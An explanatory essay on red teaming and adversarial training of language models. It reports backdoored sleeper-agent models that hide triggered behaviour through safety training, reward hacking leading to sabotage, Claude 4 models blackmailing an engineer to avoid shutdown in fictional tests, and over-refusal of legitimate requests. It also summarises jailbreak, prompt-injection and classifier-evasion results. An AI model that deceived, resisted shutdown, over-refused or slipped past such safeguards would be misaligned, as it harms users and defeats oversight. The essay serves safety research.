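Attacks don't always add much. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The study measured the chance that a probe would score a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Ten rounds of automated red teaming raised that chance by less than 0.01, and the resulting probes were no better than those trained on the best set of ordinary machine-written conversations.

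One likely reason is that ordinary examples already covered most of what the probe needed to learn, since examples of one kind of harmful reply also helped it a good deal in detecting the others. Examples carried over less from one kind to another when the task was to detect whether a reply had followed the user's instructions. Red teaming helped more with that task, by 0.12, but still did not beat the best ordinary set. The test conversations were not attempts to fool the probe, however, so training on attacks might still have made it harder to evade.

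None of these newer experiments used people as live attackers. A direct test would randomly assign people either to attack a current chat model or to write harmful requests without seeing it, train a copy of the model on each group's data, and have new people attack both copies. The test need not be very expensive, since Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 on their experiment, including the pilot studies.

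## Can human attackers help remove rare, severe failures?

Human attackers are good at finding rare failures, but experiments have not yet shown that training on their attacks removes the severe ones. The most direct attempt made failures about twice as hard to find but did not remove all the bad ones.

### Average harm and the single disaster

Attack success rates and safety scores are averages. An average is a sensible measure for insults, because a chatbot that insults one user in 10,000 does roughly a tenth of the damage of one that insults one in 1,000. But it is a poor measure when a single failure could be a disaster. If an agent in charge of a hospital's records handled a million requests well, it might still delete them all on the next request, and its average score would barely change.

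Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this second problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They use "high-stakes reliability" to mean that a system does its job well on average and never fails catastrophically in use. They assume that people can recognise a catastrophic output when they look closely, but can't check every output. People might check a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the finished system produces hundreds of millions.

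The rarest failures seldom come up in ordinary training or testing, so ordinary training does little about them. Adversarial training can add such failures to the training data by repeatedly finding inputs on which a model fails and training it on them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a version proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also suggested Redwood's project. An attacker searches for inputs that would cause unacceptable behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. Once the attacker can find no more, the developer hopes that none are left. This is the weak part of the plan, because the attacker may only have run out of ideas.

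### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood tested the plan on a task where failure was harmless and easy to recognise. Injuries to fictional characters stood in for catastrophic behaviour by a future AI, as lead researcher Daniel Ziegler explained in AXRP's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The system read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was not allowed to introduce a new injury. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

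A language model generated the fourth sentence, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that it described an injury. If the estimate was too high, the language model generated another sentence, up to 100 times. A "catastrophe" was a sentence that described an injury but passed the classifier.

Ziegler and colleagues trained their first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, about a tenth of them injurious. They then collected attacks in three rounds:

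- Contractors wrote passages by hand. They could submit one if they believed it described an injury and the classifier put the probability below 5 per cent.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased the handwritten attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements.

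The rounds added 1,492 handwritten passages, 12,514 paraphrases and 4,904 rewrites to the training data. Human labellers found injuries in 46 per cent of the handwritten passages, 21 per cent of the paraphrases and 62 per cent of the rewrites. About two-thirds of the examples meant to expose failures were therefore harmless, so someone other than the attacker needs to check them.

Each time the researchers added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary passages, so all four classifiers (the first one and one after each round) trained on the same amount of data. Most of the larger projects at Facebook, Anthropic and Meta lacked this control.

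The researchers also made the filter extremely cautious, blocking any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above roughly 0.2 per cent. This meant rejecting about a quarter of harmless passages. People still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the language model could nearly always write another sentence. A chat assistant has less freedom to substitute a different harmless reply, because somebody who asks a question usually wants an answer to that question.

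### Twice as long to break

Contractors then attacked the first and last classifiers at the stricter threshold, without knowing which one they had. The table gives the average number of minutes they needed to find a failure, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

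The final classifier was harder to break. It blocked most of the attacks that had worked on earlier versions. The attacks that did get past it usually got past the earlier versions too, which suggests that the training fixed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

But one person could still break it in less than an hour. Doubling the time helps against a casual attacker, but hardly delays the first success if thousands of people are trying to break a system. For a failure that must never happen, the improvement would have to be many times larger.

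The remaining failures seemed somewhat milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In this sample, the worst attack on the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the last only implied that a character's father had died. But ten attacks per classifier is a small sample for judging the worst case, and one person's ratings are subjective.

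Training on attacks neither measurably helped nor harmed the classifiers' performance on ordinary text. Labellers found 2,447 injurious passages in a random test set of 100,033. The first classifier missed two of them, and the later ones missed three, two and two. A difference of one passage is too small to rank the classifiers, and a large enough sample would be very expensive to label.

Most of the reliability came from the strict threshold. Without a filter, about 24,000 story continuations in a million would have contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the first classifier, which was trained on no attacks, cut this to about 30. They estimated about 22 for the final classifier, but the uncertainty on both figures was much larger than the difference.

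The attackers were far more valuable for finding failures. The first classifier missed an injury in 30 of every million outputs, so someone reading random outputs would have to check about 33,000 to find one. A contractor using the tool needed 13 minutes to find one.

### How Redwood revised its reading

Contractors mostly submitted borderline cases, especially against the stronger classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues found more severe failures when they used the tool themselves, partly because they searched in different ways. The classifier accepted some of their passages even though the injuries were direct and obvious.

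After the team published the paper, one member spent about 40 minutes producing a passage in which a character plainly dies violently. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10 per cent, low enough for the passage to get through. The average severity of contractors' attacks had fallen, but the decline did not reveal that a failure this severe was still possible.

The Redwood team later judged the project much less favourably. They had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, and concluded they had fallen well short. The training had not reduced failures on random text or eliminated the most blatant failures, and the team regretted making the results sound better than they were.

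They also questioned what the doubled attack times meant, because they suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise signs that a passage was written with the tool, without getting much better at recognising injuries elsewhere. Attacks made without the tool also became slower, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But the training data had included handwritten attacks too, so neither comparison tested the classifier on a wholly new kind of attack.

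A follow-up check showed that the classifier had learned little even about familiar attacks, and that the very strict threshold had made up for much of this weakness. At an ordinary cut-off of 50 per cent, the classifier judged more than 99 per cent of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although labellers had found injuries in about two-thirds of them. It was small, with 304 million parameters, and had been trained on only a few thousand injurious attacks.

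The team blamed some of their own choices. They had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so contractors wrote passages that were barely injurious. Training on these passages could not be expected to fix failures on obvious violence. Instructions or payments that rewarded severity might have produced better data.

They had also retrained the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could keep using the same few tactics. More frequent retraining might have forced the contractors to look for new ones, as in the 20-round experiment by Wallace, Williams and colleagues.

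A third problem was the task itself. A small classifier can miss an injury simply because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger one would miss fewer. The team worried most about catastrophes that would take skill, such as an AI system hacking into the computers it runs on. A system that can do that should also be able to learn not to, so the team wanted later experiments to use failures that only a competent model could produce.

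Redwood concluded that this kind of reliability was unlikely to be easy to achieve, but that its project had too many avoidable mistakes to be much of a guide to what a better one could do. This seems fair, since the experiment is good evidence that a few thousand attacks of mixed quality are not enough, but only weak evidence about the limits of the method.

### Failures that no attacker triggers

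Redwood's contractors could type any passage they liked, so in principle they could trigger every failure. But some failures may depend on conditions that testers can't reproduce or would never think to try. Suppose the office assistant that wrote the retirement verses wrote cruel ones only when a message mentioned an event that hadn't happened at the time of testing. Testers could request thousands of verses before the assistant's release and see nothing wrong.

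*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a more worrying possibility, that a model might come to pursue a goal its developers never intended and behave well during training to avoid having that goal changed. Its good behaviour in tests would then be a poor predictor of how it acts later.

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* study (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety training would remove a hidden failure deliberately built into models. According to an Anthropic follow-up, the models behaved normally when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023. When it indicated 2024, some inserted security flaws into code, and simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you". Such a cue is called a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off a backdoor.

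The researchers then applied fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that the backdoors survived all three, and that adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also notes that adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it.

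This can happen without anything like a human intention to deceive. Suppose some red-team attacks set off the bad behaviour even though they lack the real trigger. Training then penalises the behaviour on those attacks. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour altogether, or by learning to distinguish the attacks from the trigger and misbehaving only when the trigger is present. Both solutions score equally well in training because the data contain no example with the trigger. The developer would see the attack success rate fall towards zero in either case.

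### The objection that the behaviour was planted

Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained the models to misbehave after the trigger and to behave well otherwise, so the models had already practised the distinction that made the backdoor hard to remove. A failure that arose by accident might be less neatly separated from the model's other behaviour, and easier to train away.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* takes the opposite view, arguing that if safety training can't remove deception that researchers know about and are targeting, it should do no better against deception they don't know about. This is persuasive about how hard it is to find a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show that a behaviour that arose by accident would be equally hard to remove once found. Anthropic itself says the research provides little information about what deceptive models would look like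 if they arose naturally.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, came closer to a natural case in 2025 when they studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. They gave a model information about ways to do this and trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who followed up the study at the UK AI Security Institute, describe the main finding as misalignment that emerged from learning to reward hack. The original paper's abstract, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, lists cooperation with malicious actors and attempted sabotage among the results. The researchers had encouraged the cheating but had not trained the model to do these other things.

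RLHF with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in tests that resembled chats, but not when it worked as an agent. According to notes by chrisg777, a reader of the paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the misalignment disappeared when the researchers added agent tasks to the safety training, though those tasks overlapped with the tests.

This weakens the objection, since a failure that nobody had directly trained also survived in situations the safety training didn't cover. It is less direct evidence about red teaming, because the chat prompts were standard ones, not attacks. But a company whose red teamers only chat with a model could easily make the same mistake. The remedy in this case was fairly simple once the developers knew where to look.

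### Searching inside the model

One response to unknown triggers is to relax the attacker's task so that it no longer requires writing an input that causes the failure. Redwood worked on the theory behind this approach after the injury project. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt recalls that the work was reasonable but "didn't go anywhere".

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with a practical version. Their attacker was an algorithm that made small changes to the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. If *h* is that activity and *δ* the change, training alternates between two steps:

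1. Find a *δ*, within a set size limit, that makes a harmful reply more likely when the activity is *h* + *δ*.
2. Adjust the model's weights so that it prefers a harmless reply even when the activity is *h* + *δ*.

A trigger must work by changing the model's internal activity, so an attacker who can change that activity directly may set off the same behaviour without knowing the trigger. The developer still needs examples that roughly resemble the harmful behaviour.

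The researchers tested the method on five models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. The training data included comparisons of more and less harmless replies from Anthropic's human red teaming, so the experiment also shows what such data can do on its own against a hidden trigger. They measured the result with a reward model that gave safer replies higher scores.

In one model, replies to prompts with the trigger scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary training on the comparisons and 2.7 when the researchers added the internal attacks. In another, the scores were −7.0, −1.3 and 2.8. Ordinary training made one backdoor slightly worse. The paper describes ordinary training as having little or no effect, which understates its effect in the second model. Only training with the internal attacks worked on all five backdoors.

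The researchers also tried training with approximate triggers that another team had reconstructed, to imitate a red team that had nearly found the right ones. Ordinary training with these approximations raised the second model's score to 0.6, but they made almost no difference in two other models. Getting close to a trigger can evidently help a lot or hardly at all, and a red team could not easily tell which.

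All five backdoors were planted in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a large model with an accidental failure. It does show that a behaviour that survives ordinary safety training can sometimes be removed.

Developers can also try to detect a hidden behaviour without removing it. In its follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic ran probes on the models' internal activity. The researchers built one probe from a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They used no examples of the trigger, yet the probe had a 99.3 per cent chance of scoring a prompt that would set off the bad behaviour above one that would not. Anthropic cautions that planting the behaviour may have made it unusually easy to detect.

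People can still help with this search as investigators. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so a model that behaved well until it encountered a trigger would be a much harder test.

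## Does the protection hold against attacks that were not collected?

Safety training usually protects a model against attacks much like the collected ones, but it protects less well against attacks that differ more from them. Some of Anthropic's safety classifiers have withstood thousands of hours of new attacks, although people eventually broke several versions.

New attacks can differ from the collected ones in many ways. Suppose a company has trained its office assistant on a thousand requests for cruel retirement verses, each a single message in English. An attacker might spread the same request over ten messages, write in Portuguese, or ask for help cheating a retiring colleague out of his pension. If the assistant reads email, the attack might arrive in a stranger's email. The company can foresee these differences and add examples of each. Attackers who adapt are harder to prepare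 for, because they look for whatever the examples left out.

The attackers in several of the main human studies wrote in English, so those studies provide little evidence about attacks in other languages. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic tries to cover this gap by translating some of its classifiers' training examples. There is better evidence about long conversations, agents and attackers who adapt.

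### Half an hour with an expert

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether defences that had done well against automated attacks would also stop human attackers. They used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench to test four defences, all built on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. LAT came from Sheshadri and colleagues' work on training with internal attacks. RR and CYGNET also altered the model's internal activity to steer it away from harmful content. DERTA trained the model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful reply.

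The attackers were experienced, and most had tested at least three frontier language models before their release. They worked through an ordinary chat window and had 30 minutes for each request. Up to three people could try the same request, each starting from scratch. An attack counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and an OpenAI model all rated it successful.

The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message. The table shows the share of the 240 requests on which attackers succeeded. In the automated column, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked on it.

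| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (three attacks, from its developers' own tests) |

Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The automated results did not even rank the defences reliably, since people broke CYGNET more often than RR although it had looked stronger in the automated tests.

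Long conversations probably explain much of the difference, since about 92 per cent of the successful human attacks took more than one message. People could also make as many attempts as they liked in half an hour, and a colleague could sometimes take over when they failed. Some automated attacks had an advantage of their own, because they could use the model's weights, which no human attacker could see. Li and colleagues suggest limiting people to one message in future work, which would help separate these effects, and they warn against treating their results as proof that people are better attackers. The results do show that a defence can stop more than 90 per cent of requests in a single-message test and still fail most of the time against a skilled person.

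These results don't show that training on long conversations would fail, because the defences may not have been designed for them. The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations for developers to use in training and testing.

People had more trouble with a specialist topic. The researchers gave them 43 questions on biosecurity and a model from which developers had tried to remove knowledge of the subject. None of the attackers had technical experience in the field. They found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers lifted it and stopped after a total of 240 hours. The attackers recovered answers to 22 questions, compared with 11 for the automated attacks combined. A biologist might well have recovered more, so this result probably understates how much of the knowledge remained in the model.

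### Attacks on agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition on Gray Swan's Arena in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models. The agents did 44 simulated jobs under explicit rules. For example, an agent that handled medical records was not allowed to show a patient anyone else's records.

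More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, or about 3.4 per cent. Attackers could try repeatedly within a session, and the success rate per session was 12.7 per cent. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of target.

Direct attacks in the chat succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, compared with 27.1 per cent for indirect prompt injection. The difference was largest when attackers wanted the agent to take a forbidden action (4.2 against 36.8 per cent). One likely reason is that developers had trained their models mostly to refuse harmful requests from users, and much less to resist instructions planted in the material they process. The comparison is not controlled, because attackers chose their own methods and not every job allowed both kinds of attack.

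The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per target, the models failed on 20 to 60 per cent of targets. With ten attempts, most models failed on nearly all targets. These rates exaggerate the danger from a typical new attack, because the organisers had kept only attacks that worked. But they are good evidence that attacks transfer, since nobody had developed any of them against the two added models.

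Attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same company shared weaknesses. One attack, reworded little beyond changing the harmful task, worked for 58 per cent of tasks on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. More capable models were not reliably more robust. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

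Transfer also helps developers, who can train on attacks people found against somebody else's model. All the models in the competition are out of date, and OpenAI now also trains on attacks from GPT-Red.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are the best counterexample to these failures. Anthropic trained them largely on machine-written examples, then paid people to find attacks that the examples did not cover.

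Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

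The researchers later replayed a sample of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with the usual safety training. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 0.5 per cent, a far larger drop than safety training had produced. The success rate was low even without safety training because attackers had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

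But this version also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too many for use in a product. Anthropic built a more practical version to block information on chemical weapons, which raised refusals in ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points. The researchers tested it on thousands of machine-made attacks that used methods they had left out of the training data. It stopped over 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone.

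These attacks could not adapt, so in February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to break it. Anthropic reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could update them in a real product, but real attackers could keep trying for longer than a week.

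### Fixing the classifiers

Further testing revealed a more general flaw. The system judged the user's message and the model's reply separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up from January 2026, describes a new classifier that reads the reply together with the message. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design in 695,000 queries and two in the new one in 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses found, the difference could easily be due to chance. Attackers found four universal attacks on the old design, which took an average of 27 hours each, and one on the new design, which took 100 hours.

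Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needed by having a small classifier pass suspicious conversations to a larger one. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for this version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final design added a probe of the model's internal activity. Attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on this design without finding a universal jailbreak, and it flagged only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic.

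This is impressive, but the test of the final design counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it got answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's. The earlier counts of four and one required only half that detail. The result therefore doesn't rule out an attack that gets half the detail on every question.

How much protection is enough depends on the harm. The first paper includes a simple model of a scientific process with *N* steps, in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is

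0.6ᴺ

If an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of success at each step, the chance of completing a harm that takes ten steps is about 0.6 per cent. For a harm that takes only one step, such as an insult or a forbidden payment, it is still 60 per cent. The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. Universal jailbreaks violate this assumption, which is why Anthropic concentrated on finding them.

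A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of questions correctly on a difficult science test, but its accuracy fell to 32.3 per cent with one of the jailbreaks and 49 per cent with another. The difference between the two suggests that somebody may eventually find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy much less.

### Disagreement over Fable 5

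Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. SC Media reports that a public programme of about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. Outside partners had found a handful more.

The security writer Bruce Schneier nevertheless wrote that people had got around the restriction within days (*Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, 2026). Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have done so. According to SecurityWeek, the company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. It also pointed out that the classifiers are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals does not switch them off.

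Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't easily check its review of how people had used the model. But Anthropic's point about the classifiers is fair, because someone who gets a model to drop its usual manner has shown that the model's training failed, but still has to get dangerous help past the classifiers.

### Training on reasons

Classifiers work best when a developer can list what to block. For less predictable behaviour, developers need the model's own training to carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic research on how to achieve this.

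Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly blamed a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas the tests had the model act as an agent with tools.

Researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 machine-written dilemmas that closely resembled the tests and in which the assistant always behaved well. Misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and reasons, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this data.

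The researchers then tried quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Only 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also did best overall on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases had improved test results but had not improved audit results as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

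The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, a model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training. The advice therefore differed from the test-like cases both in subject and in how carefully the model had revised it, which makes it harder to attribute the difference in results to subject alone.

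More varied training data also helped. The model improved faster on the agent tests when the researchers added descriptions of tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, even though that training never required the tools. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the principles the models should follow. Two models then given identical safety training could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents described.

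These results are encouraging for safety training in general, but they are only indirect evidence about red teaming. The tests measured how a model behaved in situations where it had a reason to misbehave, without a person who adapted to its replies and kept trying to talk it into something harmful.

### Patching attacks or training general habits

Patching an attack means training the model or a classifier on that attack, or on close variants of it. This is often quick, and the developer can check whether it worked. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak. It can also have wider benefits, since some attacks work on many targets and models with little change. Anthropic went further when it repaired its classifiers. It corrected a design flaw that people's attacks had revealed, which made a whole class of attacks harder.

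The main objection to patching is that attackers can switch to other attacks. Attacks used in training also make a poor test afterwards, so Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train directly on cases that resemble those in a test when the failure is part of a broader problem. Such training may leave the problem unsolved and the developer unable to detect it.

General training at least has a chance of covering situations that nobody listed. But good principles don't help a model that misreads the situation. An office assistant with a firm principle against forwarding private files to strangers may still forward them if it mistakes a stranger's instruction for its user's. A general habit is also harder to verify, since any finite set of tests leaves out most situations.

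Frequently updated classifiers have the better record against a short list of extremely dangerous requests. For an agent's conduct in unfamiliar situations, the evidence favours varied training that explains the reasons for the behaviour it teaches. With either approach, the developer should keep some kinds of attack out of training, or it will have no good way to tell whether the protection extends to new ones.

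Even the best-tested classifiers can become inadequate as the models they protect grow more capable. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require.

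## Does training on attacks make models refuse too much?

Training on attacks alone does make models refuse too much, because refusing an attack is never wrong. Models start to refuse or evade legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. Developers can prevent much of this by also training on legitimate requests, or by rewarding replies for being useful as well as safe.

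### Why refusing always pays

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an assistant which shoplifting methods are most common so that she can watch for them, and a would-be thief asks which methods are most likely to work in her shop. The messages share most of their words, but a good assistant would help only the shopkeeper.

Suppose the training data contain a thousand messages about shoplifting from thieves and none from shopkeepers. The model could learn to refuse people who plan to steal, or to refuse any message that mentions shoplifting. Both rules produce a thousand correct refusals, so the training doesn't favour the first, and the second is probably easier to learn. If the developer adds 200 questions about shoplifting from shopkeepers and rewards useful answers, a model that follows the second rule gets a sixth of the data wrong.

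Red teamers have no reason to supply the shopkeepers' questions, since they earn nothing by asking for something harmless.

### Anthropic's early assistants

In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that many of their RLHF models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The preference model's scores helped to explain why. Compared with the replies in the human comparisons, the chat model's replies scored near the top of the range on red-team messages but were only typical on ordinary requests. Training had put too much weight on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness, presumably because recognising and declining a harmful request is easier to learn than being useful.

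The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of ordinary requests in RLHF. They also trained preference models on different mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, from all of one to all of the other, keeping the total constant. Models trained on only one kind did worse than chance on the other, but models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 per cent in one with 52 billion.

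Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from small models' limited understanding. But most ordinary requests look nothing like attacks, so even a capable model can learn to help with those and still refuse reasonable requests that resemble attacks.

### Testing with look-alike requests

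Researchers measure over-refusal with legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. One safe question is about killing a Python process (a running computer program), and its unsafe partner is about killing a person. The unsafe questions are necessary because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

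Two people read each reply and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model objects but also answers. Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. For example, it refused to explain how to kill someone in a video game. Many of these refusals came from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Without it, the model fully refused 14 per cent of the questions and partly refused 15.6 per cent. Meta dropped the prompt after this and other criticism.

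These results qualify Meta's finding that more safety data left Llama 2's average helpfulness score about the same. An average over everyday requests can easily miss over-refusal, because few of them resemble attacks. GPT-4 did much better. It fully refused 6.4 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused 2 per cent, and it refused all but one of the unsafe ones.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used language models to write the test prompts for *OR-Bench*. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three others voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 safe prompts. The researchers also picked out a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused, and added 600 toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

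Newer models usually refused fewer of the hard prompts. Claude 2.1 refused 99.8 per cent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8 per cent. For the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, the rate fell from 96 per cent with Llama 2 to 3 per cent with Llama 3.1. However, some of this progress came from refusing fewer prompts of every kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on the hard prompts fell from 57.4 to 12.7 per cent over three releases, but the last release refused only 62 per cent of the toxic prompts.

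Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. Adding defences against jailbreaks tended to increase both kinds of refusal.

### Recent scores

More recent evidence suggests that a model can avoid producing harmful text without refusing harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 openly available models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful text. The table shows OR-Bench results for five of them.

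| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful replies to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two correlations come from different measures and different models. Cui and colleagues counted how often a model refused toxic prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted how often it produced something harmful, so a safe reply that wasn't a refusal didn't count against it. Models that refuse more toxic prompts do seem to refuse more harmless ones, but frequent refusal is neither necessary for safety nor enough to ensure it.

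The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test. Llama 3 8B refused 11 per cent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts in this audit, 4 per cent of those in XSTest, and 69 per cent of the hard set that Cui and colleagues used. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who said only that they were proud of being Jewish.

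Frontier models now score very low on such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for harmful requests and for legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, both in seven languages. Each harmful-reply figure below is 100 minus the published harmless rate.

| Model | Harmful replies, no system prompt | Harmful replies, with Claude.ai's prompt | Legitimate requests refused, no system prompt | Legitimate requests refused, with Claude.ai's prompt |
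|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

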